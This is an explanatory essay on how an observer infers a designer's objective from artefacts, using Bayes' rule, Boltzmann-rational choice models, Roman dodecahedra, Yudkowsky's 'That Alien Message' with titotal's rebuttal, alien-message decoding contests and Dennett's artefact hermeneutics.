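# Inferring a designer's objectives from a few artefacts

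## How an observer infers a designer's objective from an artefact

People often have to work out what someone was trying to achieve from the things that person made. An archaeologist does this with a tool whose makers had no writing, and an engineer does it with a rival's machine. In both cases, the observer has one or a few artefacts and some knowledge of the circumstances, and wants to recover the aim behind the designer's choices.

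Roman dodecahedra show how hard it can be to infer a designer's objective from an artefact. They are hollow copper-alloy objects, 4 to 11 centimetres across, with twelve five-sided faces, a round hole in each face and a knob on every corner. Since 1739 people have found about 130, mostly in the north-western provinces of the empire and none in Italy. They date from the second to the fourth century AD, and scholars have found no Roman mention or picture of them. People have published more than fifty explanations, including a surveying instrument, a gauge for clipped coins, a frame for knitting gloves and a test piece to show a metalworker's skill.

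The *observer* is whoever sees the artefact and draws conclusions about its designer. The *designer* is the person, group or process whose choices shaped it. The definition includes processes because natural selection also produces things that look suited to a purpose. In *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, for example, Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021) use prior probabilities to express theories of what a neural system does optimally, then test how well the theories hold against experimental data.

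An *artefact* is any output that the observer can inspect. The standard definition in philosophy, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, is narrower and covers only things that someone intentionally made, by modifying some material, for a purpose. That excludes waste such as the shavings from a woodcarving, but archaeologists have reason to keep waste, since a discarded flint chip can show how the toolmaker worked. A state of affairs can also be an artefact. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of shoes in a neat row at an entrance, which are evidence of what someone wants because that person took the trouble to arrange them.

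The *objective* is what the designer was trying to achieve. For calculation, it helps to write the objective as a score that ranks the possible artefacts. If the objective is a strong bridge, every bridge the designer could have built gets a score. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (2020) describes how neuroscientists explain a system by its goal in the same way, writing the goal as an objective function and looking for the best solution under given constraints. *Background information* is anything else relevant to the inference that the artefact does not show, such as prices, materials, the designer's skill, or how this artefact rather than another reached the observer.

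### Production, effect and purpose

People easily confuse how an artefact was made, what it does, and what it was for. Archaeologists understand fairly well how Roman metalworkers made the dodecahedra. They cast them by the lost-wax method, usually soldered the knobs on afterwards, finished the outside and left the inside rough. This narrows the possible purposes a little, because it shows what the maker was willing to pay for. A knitting frame, for example, seems less likely because bronze is an odd material for one. But the method of production doesn't settle the purpose, and the same is true of much older objects. At Ubeidiya, near the Sea of Galilee, archaeologists found around 600 stone balls about 1.4 million years old, and showed that toolmakers had deliberately made them spherical. Nobody knows why, though some researchers suspect that hunters threw them.

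Sometimes it is hard to tell whether an object was designed at all. Yampolskiy (2016), in *On the Origin of Samples*, imagines a laboratory with fifty engineered organisms and fifty evolved ones, no records, and scientists who must sort them. He argues that the task is unsolvable in general if the two origins are equally likely beforehand and nothing limits the computing resources of the processes that might have generated each sample. Much of the usual evidence fits both origins. The blind spot of the eye looks like the work of a process without foresight, but incompetent engineers leave flaws too. Both origins can also leave outdated features, such as the wings of flightless birds and the ashtrays in aeroplanes. The argument depends heavily on its two assumptions. Yampolskiy lists evidence that would distinguish the origins, such as a long meaningful text in the DNA, or a history too short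 for evolution to have produced the organism. An observer of bridges or bronzes also seldom has reason to start by treating the two origins as equally likely.

An artefact can have uses its designer did not intend, and it can fail to do what it was designed for. A dinner plate can also serve as a saucer under a flowerpot or, in a stack, as a press for tofu. The philosopher Beth Preston, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, calls holding food the plate's proper function and the flowerpot use a system function, a role the plate happens to play in some larger arrangement. A prototype that never worked still had a purpose, and so did a fertility talisman that never affected anyone's fertility. An observer who looked only at effects could not identify the talisman's purpose.

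Philosophers disagree about what fixes an artefact's function. Karen Neander thinks it is enough that the designer believed or hoped the artefact would have some effect and selected it for that effect. Ruth Millikan looks first to history. On her account, a can opener is for opening cans because earlier can openers did so and people reproduced them for that reason. She also counts the maker's intention, which is the only basis for its function when a prototype has no predecessors. The dispute matters to an observer because a craftsman who copied an inherited pattern may have wanted little more than another one like it. In that case, the objective worth recovering belongs to the tradition he copied from.

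### Bayes' rule for objectives

An observer who has some candidate objectives can weigh them with Bayes' rule:

P(objective | artefact, background) = P(artefact | objective, background) × P(objective | background) ÷ P(artefact | background)

The vertical bar means "given". P(objective | background) is the *prior*, the probability of the objective before the observer takes the artefact into account. P(artefact | objective, background) is the *likelihood*, the probability that a designer with that objective, in those circumstances, would have made this artefact. The left-hand side is the *posterior*. The divisor is the same for every objective and only makes the posteriors add up to one.

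Suppose an observer finds a thick stone bridge and considers whether its builder wanted it to be cheap, strong or good to look at. She has no reason to favour any of these objectives, so she gives each a prior of one third. She judges that a builder who cared about cheapness would build such a bridge with probability 0.1, one who cared about strength with probability 0.6, and one who cared about looks with probability 0.3. She then finds a second thick stone bridge by the same builder. She treats the two bridges as independent given the objective, so she multiplies by the same likelihoods again.

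| Objective | Prior | Likelihood of one bridge | Posterior after one | Likelihood of both | Posterior after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapness | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Strength | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Looks | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

After one bridge, the posteriors equal the likelihoods only because the priors are equal and the likelihoods happen to sum to one. Likelihoods under different hypotheses need not sum to one. After two bridges they sum to 0.46, so the observer has to divide each likelihood by 0.46 to get the posterior.

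She can compare two objectives directly with the *Bayes factor*, the ratio of the likelihoods of the same evidence under each. One bridge gives a factor of 6 for strength over cheapness and 2 for strength over looks; two bridges give 36 and 4. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds, so the factor measures what the evidence contributes, separately from her prior beliefs. If she had known the parish to be poor and had started out thinking cheapness nine times as probable as strength, one bridge would have left cheapness ahead by nine to six, and two would have put strength ahead by four to one.

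An observer has to restrict the candidate objectives. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* notes that when an evolved system falls short of the optimum, a theorist can restore its optimality by assuming an additional hidden cost. In the same way, an observer who allows every conceivable objective can explain any artefact. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes the same difficulty in how people interpret one another's actions. The problem is ill-posed, meaning that the data alone do not determine an answer, so solving it requires strong prior knowledge of agents' goals. But a list of candidates can also be too short. The posteriors for the bridge's three candidate objectives add up to one even if the builder's real concern, a deck wide enough for cattle, is not among them.

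### From objectives to likelihoods

The observer guessed the figures 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. To derive them, she needs a model that predicts which artefacts a designer with a given objective would probably make. Bayes' rule then uses those predictions to infer the objective from the artefact. Baker and colleagues built such a model for figures moving through simple mazes. Each step carries a penalty until the figure reaches its goal, with a larger penalty for diagonal steps than for straight ones, and the figure usually takes the route with the lowest total penalty. This gives a probability for every path, given the goal and the layout of the walls. The layout is background information that affects the likelihood, so a detour is weak evidence about the goal if a wall blocked the direct way. The procedure always returns some answer, even from very little data. According to *Emotion prediction as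 computation over a generative theory of mind*, even one observed action can lead people to revise their estimate of what someone wants.

A common choice for the forward model is the *Boltzmann-rational* designer, who picks better options more often without always picking the best:

P(design | objective, options) = exp(β × score of the design) ÷ the sum of exp(β × score) over all the options

The probability that a designer chooses a design is proportional to exp(β × its score), where β represents the designer's reliability. When β is zero the choice is random, and as β grows without limit the designer always takes the best option, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) traces this model to work by Luce in 1959 and counts it among the most widely used models of imperfect decision-making. Inverse reinforcement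 learning, which infers a reward function by inverting a model of behaviour, often uses it, as *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) explains.

The bridge example shows how β affects the inference. If the builder chooses between thick stone and slender timber and β is 1, the likelihoods of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 follow from stone scoring 2.20 points below timber on cheapness, 0.41 above it on strength and 0.85 below it on looks. Doubling β without changing the scores raises the posterior for strength after a single bridge from 0.60 to 0.81, because a more reliable builder would be less likely to choose stone for either of the other reasons. When β is zero, the builder is equally likely to choose stone or timber under every objective, so the observer learns nothing. When β is very large, the posterior is almost entirely on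 strength, the only objective on which stone scores higher. Jeon and colleagues describe this limit as a constraint, in which the observer keeps the objectives under which the chosen option scores at least as well as every alternative and discards the rest.

Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula for an agent who settles for an option whose expected score is within some margin of the best. Of all the distributions that meet this condition, the Boltzmann distribution has the greatest entropy, so it assumes the least beyond the condition itself. This is a reason to use the formula when little else is known about how a designer chooses, but a weaker reason to think that bridge builders actually choose this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that other models of noisy choice are equally intuitive, such as one in which the designer maximises a score altered by random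 errors.

The formula's result also depends on how the observer lists the options. *LESS is More* (2020) gives the example of a person who can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right by equally good paths. The model puts the probability of going left at 0.5 when there is one path on each side, but at 0.25 when there are three nearly identical paths on the right, although the person faces much the same choice. The bridge calculation has the same weakness. If the observer counts the timber bridge twice, once with a plain rail and once with a painted one, the posterior for strength rises from 0.60 to 0.65, although she has learned nothing new about the builder. To correct this, *LESS is More* proposes taking into account how similar the options are to each other.

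Systematic error distorts the inference more than noise does. A builder who always overestimates the load will build thick bridges even when he wants them cheap. No value of β describes him, because β only sets how widely choices scatter around the best one. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues more generally that if a model cannot explain what people do when their reward is known, an observer cannot use it to recover the correct reward from behaviour alone.

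### When stone was the only material

Suppose the observer learns that the builder could get only stone, and that any stone bridge over that river had to be thick. That leaves one option, so the numerator and denominator of the Boltzmann formula are identical, and the likelihood is 1 whether the builder wanted cheapness, strength or looks. Every Bayes factor is 1, and the posterior returns to the prior of one third each, even though the bridge is the same. The second bridge does not change this, and more bridges built under the same constraints would not either. Jeon and colleagues warn more generally that an observer who cannot see the options has to assume them, and may get them wrong and so infer the wrong reward.

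She is likely to be unsure about the materials too. If she thinks there is an even chance that stone was the only one available, each likelihood becomes the average of 1 and its earlier value. The probability that strength was the objective is then 0.40 after one bridge and 0.39 after two. It falls slightly because a second stone bridge by the same builder makes it more likely that he had only stone to build with, and this outweighs the extra support for strength. The table hides this effect because it treats the bridges as independent, assuming the same background each time.

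### Four views of what the inference can yield

Few people dispute the arithmetic, but people disagree about how much an observer can infer with it. The most optimistic view is that very few observations, perhaps only one, can be enough to identify the objective. A second view is that an observer can infer an artefact's purpose from what it does best. A third is that the artefact reveals little until the observer has learned about its designer from some other source. A fourth is that the observer should spread probability over many objectives, and that further evidence may or may not narrow the spread.

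The views differ on whether an observer can separate what designers wanted from what they were able to do. They also differ on how much it matters how the artefacts reached the observer, and on how sure anyone can reasonably be after seeing only a few.

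## The view that very few observations can be enough

The best-known case for this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In it, people on Earth receive a signal from unknown senders and work out the physics of the senders' universe from a handful of pictures. The story is a parable about artificial intelligence, in which humanity represents the machine and the senders represent its makers, but the argument applies to evidence of any kind. Yudkowsky thinks people badly underestimate how much a capable enough observer could learn from very little data.

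### Reading the grids

One night some stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second or so, each by a factor of exactly 256. Astronomers record each brightening as a one and each dimming as a zero, and collect 4,194,304 bits over about seven weeks. The bits fall into groups of 32, and the sequence roughly repeats every 512 groups, so they lay it out as a grid with 512 columns and 256 rows. At first they take it for a picture with four colour channels. But neighbouring cells are more alike within a row than within a column, which they would not expect of an ordinary flat picture.

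After years of work, two models remain. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, where three of the dimensions behave differently from the other two. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a rule that updates each cell according to the cells around it. To test the models, the researchers show bright students only the first 32 rows, ask them to devise their own models, and check how well these predict the remaining 224. A model fitted to all 256 rows can match their accidental features, but the students cannot fit theirs to accidents in rows they haven't seen. The students arrive at the same two models and find nothing better. Other people have fitted more complicated models to the whole grid, but everyone regards those as probably worthless.

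Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits settle the question, because they fit small movements of the objects in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like the next state of any of the leading automata. The third grid contains information about acceleration, and the researchers have to make major revisions to their physics. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

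An observer could test a guess about a designer's objective by using it to predict the designer's next work. For example, if she thinks a bridge builder wanted strength, she can predict his next bridge before she sees it. The test only helps if the rival objectives lead to different predictions.

### What the characters conclude about the senders

The characters take much longer to learn anything about the senders than to work out the physics. When the flickering starts, some cautious thinkers doubt that it is a message. They argue that anyone who can alter stars across a galaxy could have signalled with a big torch, and that whatever is behind the flickering may not have motives like ours. The later success with the physics doesn't resolve their doubts, because the characters can predict the fifth grid without knowing why anyone sent the grids.

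The characters get an answer only after millennia, by which time they have received hundreds of grids, one every ten years. They can now see that some of the objects have tentacles, which they use to move other objects and make particular signs. The characters conclude that the senders are trying to teach them to say "rock". Because the lesson is so elementary, they infer that the senders have underestimated them, and so guess that the senders are not very bright. The story's evolutionary psychologists add that the senders probably evolved asexually, with occasional exchanges of genes and brain content, because this seems the most likely way for such dim creatures to have built a technological civilisation.

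The characters base their conclusion about teaching on behaviour they have watched over many frames. Their conclusion about intelligence is weaker, since a clever teacher who knew nothing about the pupils might also start with "rock". So even in the most optimistic account of learning from little data, the observers need a great deal of data to learn what the senders want, and they must already know what teaching looks like. Several readers objected that the characters succeed only because they can compare the pictures with a whole world of their own, including its physics. Another replied that a machine with internet access would have all of that knowledge too.

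### How much one bit can contribute

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what an observer can learn from data. On average, one more bit cannot remove more than half of the probability that the observer still has spread over the hypotheses. To see why, suppose that every hypothesis makes a definite prediction about the next bit, and that the hypotheses predicting a one have a total probability of p. If a one arrives, the observer discards the other hypotheses, which hold 1 − p. If a zero arrives, she discards p. She expects a one with probability p, so the share she expects to discard is:

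p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

The share she expects to discard is largest, at one half, when p is one half. If she is already 90 per cent sure that the next bit will be a one, she expects to discard only 18 per cent. A zero would remove 90 per cent, but she expects a zero only one time in ten.

At the fastest rate, each bit of data halves the number of equally likely hypotheses, so 30 bits reduce a billion to one. If each bit removes only a quarter of the probability, it takes about 72. Scholars of the Roman dodecahedra are not short of data in this sense, because choosing among the fifty or so explanations would take about six bits at the fastest rate, and a single photograph of a dodecahedron contains millions.

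Two other limits that Yudkowsky mentions explain the difficulty better. A redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit carries no information about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across the worlds the observer considers probable. Most bits in the photograph record lighting, corrosion and details of shape that are about equally likely under many of the explanations. The bridge whose builder could get only stone is an extreme case, since no measurement of it would reveal his objective.

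To show how far people fall short of the limit, Yudkowsky compares them with *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and favours the simple ones. In the standard version, a hypothesis is a computer program that could have produced the data, and its prior weight halves with every extra bit of length:

weight of a program = 2^(−length in bits)

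The observer discards every program whose output disagrees with the data and predicts what comes next from the remaining programs, in proportion to their weights. Suppose the data are 1,000 digits that alternate between zero and one. A program that prints "01" over and over might be 50 bits long, while one that stores the digits individually needs about 1,000. Both reproduce the data, but the short program has about 2^950 times the weight, so the observer is practically certain that the pattern will continue.

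No real computer can do this, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever produce an output. Yudkowsky uses the method only to show the upper limit of what an observer could infer. He imagines an observer with infinite computing power who simulates every universe with simple physics and picks out those in which someone on an Earth sees the stars flicker in the recorded order. The observer could then partly learn anything about the senders that correlates even slightly with the signal. One reader objected that this assumes the universe follows computable rules. Another answered that ours does, at least as closely as current science requires.

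When the method is used to infer objectives, its results depend heavily on how it weights the candidate programs. Programs containing curious, lonely or hostile senders could all produce the same flickering, so the data would not distinguish between them. The observer would have to favour the shortest program, and people dispute whether simplicity is a good guide to preferences.

### Three frames of a falling apple

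Yudkowsky's most disputed claim is that a superintelligence that reasons by Bayes' rule and sees the world through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might favour Newtonian mechanics, but general relativity would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". If the first frame showed a bent blade of grass, the superintelligence might guess the theory from that frame alone. Yudkowsky believes that human civilisation would also think of it, given ten years to study each frame. His reason is that mathematicians often invent structures before anyone has a use for them, as Riemann did with the geometries that Einstein later needed.

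In a 2023 reply, a computational physicist who writes as titotal took Yudkowsky to mean that three frames would make Newtonian gravity one of the most probable theories, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would give general relativity a fairly high probability. This is more than Yudkowsky wrote. Yudkowsky may have meant only that the superintelligence would come up with the equations, as titotal recognises, but titotal points out that a monkey at a typewriter could do that too. For titotal, the important question is whether the superintelligence could use what it had learned from the frames.

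titotal grants that the first few frames would be very informative. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the marks near its centre move further than those near its edge. Some marks disappear at one side and new ones appear at the other. From this the superintelligence could infer a solid object in three dimensions, and a third frame would allow it to consider acceleration. After that the frames mostly repeat one another, and the twenty-first adds very little to the first twenty. Higher resolution doesn't necessarily help either. In a dark room with the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera is hardly better than the one for the Game Boy. Yudkowsky's own story has the same pattern of diminishing returns, since the fourth grid adds little to the first three.

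titotal also argues that rival theories predict the same pictures. The apple would fall in the same way if the ground exerted a constant force on everything, or if the camera were in a spaceship that was accelerating steadily. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture that is about 10^25 times as massive as the apple, with its centre millions of metres away. Even if the superintelligence thought of such an object, it could not find out how the attraction depends on distance. Over a fall of one metre towards the Earth, an inverse-square force grows by about three parts in ten million and an inverse-cube force by about five. A webcam cannot detect either change.

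Filming two apples to see whether they attract each other would not help. If each has a mass of 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, Newton's law gives a force of:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. The acceleration in titotal's essay is about ten times too small, but the error does not affect the argument. In ten seconds, each apple would move just over a billionth of a metre. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, which is more than seven billion times the attraction between the apples.

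Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed very heavy balls, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The observations that favoured Einstein over Newton came from Mercury's orbit and from starlight passing close to the Sun. Images of blades of grass are no more informative than images of apples, because the shape of a blade depends on stiffness, density and internal structure that the camera does not record.

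The essay includes a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and titotal asks readers to work out how anyone could deduce general relativity from them. Both are computer graphics, made with software that used neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. A reader added that the frames might equally come from an animation in which the artist ignored physics. This is the most serious objection for anyone who studies artefacts, because a picture is itself an artefact, and an observer who treats it as a neutral record of the world fails to account for its maker.

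### Considering a hypothesis and having evidence for it

Readers of titotal's essay on LessWrong disagreed about whether general relativity deserves a lower prior than Newton's theory. One argued that an inverse-square force is equally good evidence for both, and that Einstein's equations might seem just as simple to a superintelligence fluent in curved geometry. titotal replied that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols and is easier to compute. The reader answered that ease of computation does not matter, because Solomonoff induction favours short descriptions rather than fast ones. titotal conceded that general relativity may have been the simplest theory for Einstein, who already knew about electromagnetism and special relativity, but said that a superintelligence with three frames would know about neither. The reader did not defend the claim about three frames and accepted that it might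 be overstated.

Another reader pointed out that a program has to reproduce the actual frames, so it must describe the camera, the apple and the planet as well as the law of gravity. These descriptions take far more bits than the law. A program with a more complicated law and a simpler account of the scene could therefore be shorter overall and receive more weight. The same problem would arise with an artefact, since the designer's objective is only a small part of a full account of how the artefact came to exist.

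Separating the prior from the Bayes factor resolves much of the disagreement. Considering a theory means giving it some prior probability, which an inventive observer can do before seeing any frames. But Newton's and Einstein's theories make practically identical predictions about three webcam frames, so the Bayes factor between them is about 1. Yudkowsky's claim, read literally, is only that the superintelligence would consider general relativity, and titotal's reply doesn't rule that out. But that claim is little help with an artefact like the Roman dodecahedron, for which scholars already have plenty of explanations to consider but lack evidence that would tell them apart.

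Readers of *That Alien Message* had a similar exchange about what such a video could reveal about the people who filmed it. One doubted that a machine could work out human psychology from a video of a falling rock, because many alien species could have made the same video. Another replied with a list of things the machine might learn:

- the strength of gravity and the density of the air
- what the rock is made of
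- that the makers of the camera see in three colours
- that they see at all, rather than finding their way by sonar

The first reader agreed that these facts would narrow the possibilities a little but thought a wide range of psychologies would still fit them. That seems right. A species with four kinds of colour receptor would probably have built a different camera, so the video is some evidence about its makers' senses. But the makers could have filmed the rock to study gravity, test the camera or pass the time.

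### The LessWrong contest of 2022

In 2008 one reader of the story asked for a proof of concept, and in June 2022 a member of LessWrong organised a contest that provided a small one. The organiser posted a binary file with a backstory in which someone at NASA sends it to a friend, a professional cryptanalyst, as a possible message from aliens. Participants had to describe the process that generated the file, ideally by writing a short program that produced it. They could work together and had about two weeks, but they solved the problem in two days.

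The file contained 2,095 numbers of 64 bits each, which makes it about a thirtieth of the size of the first grid in the story. A short program had generated them by repeatedly adding to a list that began with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. At each step the program looks at the next two numbers it has not yet used, a and b:

- If both are between −2 and 2, it adds a × b + 1, a − b and b − a to the end of the list, then moves on two places.
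- Otherwise it adds a ÷ 2 and moves on one place.

The first number it adds is 0.65, half of 1.3, because 2.1 is too large for the other rule.

One participant read the file as floating-point numbers, the standard way computers store decimals, and noticed that all the values fell roughly between −4 and 4. Others spotted neighbouring numbers that differed only in sign. The eventual solver saw that some numbers were half of an earlier one, worked out the remaining relationships, and wrote a program that reproduced the file exactly.

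The organiser took this as evidence for the power of intelligence but thought the contest had been too easy. The file used a standard encoding that many programmers know, and it contained the program's entire run rather than a series of measurements from a much larger system. The contest may also have been unfairly hard in one respect, because the organiser suspected that the backstory led many people to reject floating-point numbers despite the evidence for them, presumably because aliens would be unlikely to use a human standard. If so, false background information about the designer had lowered the prior of the correct hypothesis.

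The participants recovered the generating rule completely. They could also have worked out the purpose of its halving step, which the organiser included to keep the numbers from growing out of control. But they could not have worked out from the numbers why the file was made. People know this because the organiser explained that the aim was to test how realistic Yudkowsky's story was, and that floating-point numbers were chosen partly because everyone's computer would round them in the same way. The organiser had also said in the announcement that a short program might exist, which someone who finds an unexplained object does not know.

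In the forum argument that prompted the contest, a sceptic described a file containing a megabyte of readings from a machine's sensors. A reader could easily compress it and might notice a four-byte value that recurs every 20 bytes and changes slowly. But the four bytes might be a whole number, a decimal, or two separate readings side by side. Even after settling that, the reader would need to know the type of sensor and its calibration table to turn the value into a temperature. The sceptic's opponent held that predicting data well and understanding it are usually the same thing. The contest supports this for a file that is the complete output of a short program, but the meaning of the sensor readings depends on facts that are not in the file.

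A harder challenge followed on the forum the same summer. Its author expected nobody to solve it, and the discussion beneath it contains no solution. This is only weak evidence that the problem was too difficult, because one commenter thought that many people had used up their effort and interest on the first contest. The organiser of the first contest had warned that it is easy to make such a puzzle too hard. If the file came from a cryptographic random-number generator, the task would be nearly impossible, even though the program that generated it could be quite short. Solomonoff induction would give such a program a high weight, but a person might never find it.

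### Messages made to be understood

An earlier contest used a message whose designer wanted people to understand it. *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (Heller, 2017) describes an invented alien message that Heller posted online in April 2016. The message has 1,902,341 bits, a number whose only prime factors are 7, 359 and 757, which suggests seven pages of 359 by 757 dots. The first page shows the size of the frame. The second counts from 0 to 756 in binary and the third lists the first 757 prime numbers, so that readers learn how the message represents numbers.

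The other four pages are pictures, each headed by two numbers, a length and a time. The first picture shows a wave, and its numbers are the wavelength on which the message supposedly arrived and the 50 years it took to travel. Decoders who recognised these could work out the units and apply them to the other pictures, one of which shows an alien 2.45 metres tall with a lifetime of 180 years.

Heller received 66 correct solutions from 71 people and estimates that about half were fully independent. Few answers were correct before someone posted a spoiler online on 7 May, and most were correct afterwards. Heller had also offered three hints, including that the message was a black-and-white image. His six questions helped too, because anyone who read the one about the senders' typical height knew to look for a body and a measurement. Heller says no one has yet shown that people would interpret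 the numbers correctly without such questions. He adds that a real message might have no single correct interpretation.

The contest also produced some inferences about the designer. One participant noticed that 359, the width of a page, is the largest prime below 360, the number of degrees in a circle. Heller says that this was a coincidence, though it would have been natural to conclude from it that the senders divide circles into 360 degrees, as people do.

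Heller himself inferred a motive in his answers, which the Planetary Habitability Laboratory (2016) published. He argued that the senders must know we exist, because they used the travel time to Earth as their unit when they could have used the period of the radio wave. This is a sound way to infer an objective from a design choice, because any receiver could have used the wave period, while the travel time makes sense only at the right distance. The senders would therefore be more likely to choose the travel time if they were addressing Earth. In the later paper, Heller says more cautiously that we do not know whether they have found us. Many participants took the number to be the wave period anyway.

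The senders in this argument are fictional, however. Heller designed the message to find out whether people with no training could read one like it and whether social media could help to decode a real message. He admitted that he did not know the answer to one of the six questions, about the kind of object the senders live on, so no observer could have recovered an intended answer to it.

A more recent project, *A Sign in Space*, deliberately left its message open to interpretation. A European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted the message, which the artist Daniela DePaulis had created with astronomers and computer scientists. DePaulis reports in *A Sign in Space Message Decoded* that a father and daughter decoded it in June 2024, more than a year after the project began. They found that the message contained 625 points resembling a star map, and that a cellular automaton rearranged these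 points into diagrams of five amino acids after 6,625 steps. The father could also run the automaton backwards to recover the star map.

ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024) identifies the pair as Ken and Keli Chaffin and describes the interpretation as still open. The television station KVIA reported that they had discussed hundreds of possible meanings. The amino acids seem to break apart and move out through space if the sequence begins with them, but if it begins with the star map, the scattered points come together to form them. DePaulis and her colleagues had no plans to confirm or deny any interpretation soon. The Chaffins could check their rule by running it and seeing the amino acids appear, but they have no comparable way to check the message's meaning.

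## The view that purpose can be read from what an artefact does best

The Chaffins could not check what their message meant, but someone who finds a machine can at least try it out. If the machine does one job very well and others badly, that job is a natural guess at its purpose. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1990) turned this into a general method in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*. He assumes that an artefact is well designed for something and looks for the task it would suit best. He calls this artefact hermeneutics, after the theory of interpreting texts, and thinks people interpret texts, one another and living organisms in the same way.

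### Dennett's examples

The Antikythera mechanism is an assembly of bronze gears from ancient Greece, found in a shipwreck at the start of the twentieth century. Dennett concludes that it was almost certainly an orrery, a mechanical model of the planets, rather than a clock or the works of a moving statue. His proof is that it would have been a good orrery. The speeds that scholars calculated for its wheels fit what the Greeks knew about the motions of the planets.

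Dennett's second example is the cerce, a device that medieval builders used in constructing cathedral vaults. The architectural historian Viollet-le-Duc thought it was a movable piece of staging. John Fitchen argued that it would have been too weak for this when extended, and would have left irregularities that the vaults' surfaces don't have. He concluded that the cerce was only an adjustable template, and supported this by working out a more elegant way to hold up the stones during building. Dennett generalises from such arguments that if an object would have made a clearly inferior cherry-pitter, that counts against its having been one.

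What an artefact does best depends on what else is available. Dennett points out that a sad-iron, a solid metal iron once heated on a stove, is now much better for holding up books than for ironing clothes, at least compared with modern irons. An observer who judged it by today's alternatives would wrongly conclude that its Victorian maker intended it as a bookend. To infer the intended purpose, the observer has to compare it with the other irons the maker could have made.

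### Why Dennett gives the inventor no special authority

Dennett borrows the idea of the "intentional fallacy" from the literary critics William Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley, who used the term for the mistake of treating an author's intentions as the authority on what a text means. Dennett accepts that asking the author usually works for a shopping list or a computer manual. But authors forget what they meant, and some sincerely defend a poor reading of their own work. Examining an author's brain might not help either, because a description of the intention written there would be another text to interpret. Dennett once umpired a baseball game and signalled "out" with his thumb while shouting "safe". When the players asked which he had meant, he did not know.

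Inventors can be confused too. Someone trying to make a new kind of alarm clock might only make a paperweight. Turing and von Neumann did not have word processing in mind, but their machine turned out to be very good at it. Dennett therefore calls the inventor "just another user", who happens to know more than most about the device. He claims that observers can judge function more reliably, and in ways likely to stay useful, if they ignore the record of how a thing was developed. *Artifacts and Their Functions* (Eaton, 2020) also rejects the common view that an artefact's function depends on its maker's intentions.

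However, what an artefact is for in this sense can differ from what its designer was trying to achieve. Dennett allows that it may be an incontrovertible historical fact that someone made a thing for a particular purpose, but he doubts that this fact reveals much about the thing's current functions. An observer who wants to know the designer's objective is looking for that fact, so Dennett's reasons for ignoring blueprints do not apply to her, and a blueprint is some of the best evidence she could have.

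Dennett seems to move between the two questions. Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, trace this to his idea of the *design stance*, in which people predict what a thing will do by assuming that its parts have functions and perform them well. He sometimes argues that the designer's intentions are irrelevant to those functions, but elsewhere he describes reverse engineering as reconstructing the original engineers' reasons. Vermaas and colleagues propose splitting the stance in two. In the teleological design stance, the observer assigns purposes to a thing without assuming that anyone designed it. Anyone who infers a designer's objectives takes the intentional designer stance, which also assumes that a rational designer gave the thing those purposes.

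### Good fit as a likelihood

For an observer who takes the second stance, good performance is evidence about the objective, and Bayes' rule shows how much it is worth:

Bayes factor = P(good fit to the task | designed for that task) ÷ P(good fit to the task | designed for something else)

One of Dennett's examples is an obsolete mainframe computer that its owner uses to anchor a boat. It works well because it is heavy, but any mainframe of that period would have been heavy whether or not its engineers wanted an anchor, so the fit is no evidence that they did. The Antikythera mechanism has gears that turn at the rates of the planets. The maker of a clock or a moving statue would have had little reason to include such gears, so they are much better evidence that the designer wanted to model the planets' motions.

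An accidental match is more likely if the observer has searched for one. Suppose she compares each of three sets of gears with one astronomical period, and gears made for another purpose would come close to a given period one time in fifty. All three sets would match by accident once in 125,000 cases. If she instead tries ten periods on each set and keeps whichever fits, the chance of an accidental match rises to about 18 per cent for each set, and all three would match about once in 160 cases. The same problem affects the search for the task an artefact suits best, because someone who tries enough tasks will find one it suits quite well.

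Poor performance is evidence in the same way. A skilled maker who wanted to pit cherries would be unlikely to produce a bad cherry-pitter, but a beginner would be much more likely to. Fitchen's argument about the vaults is strong because it depends little on the builders' skill. If they had used the cerce as staging, the stones would probably show it.

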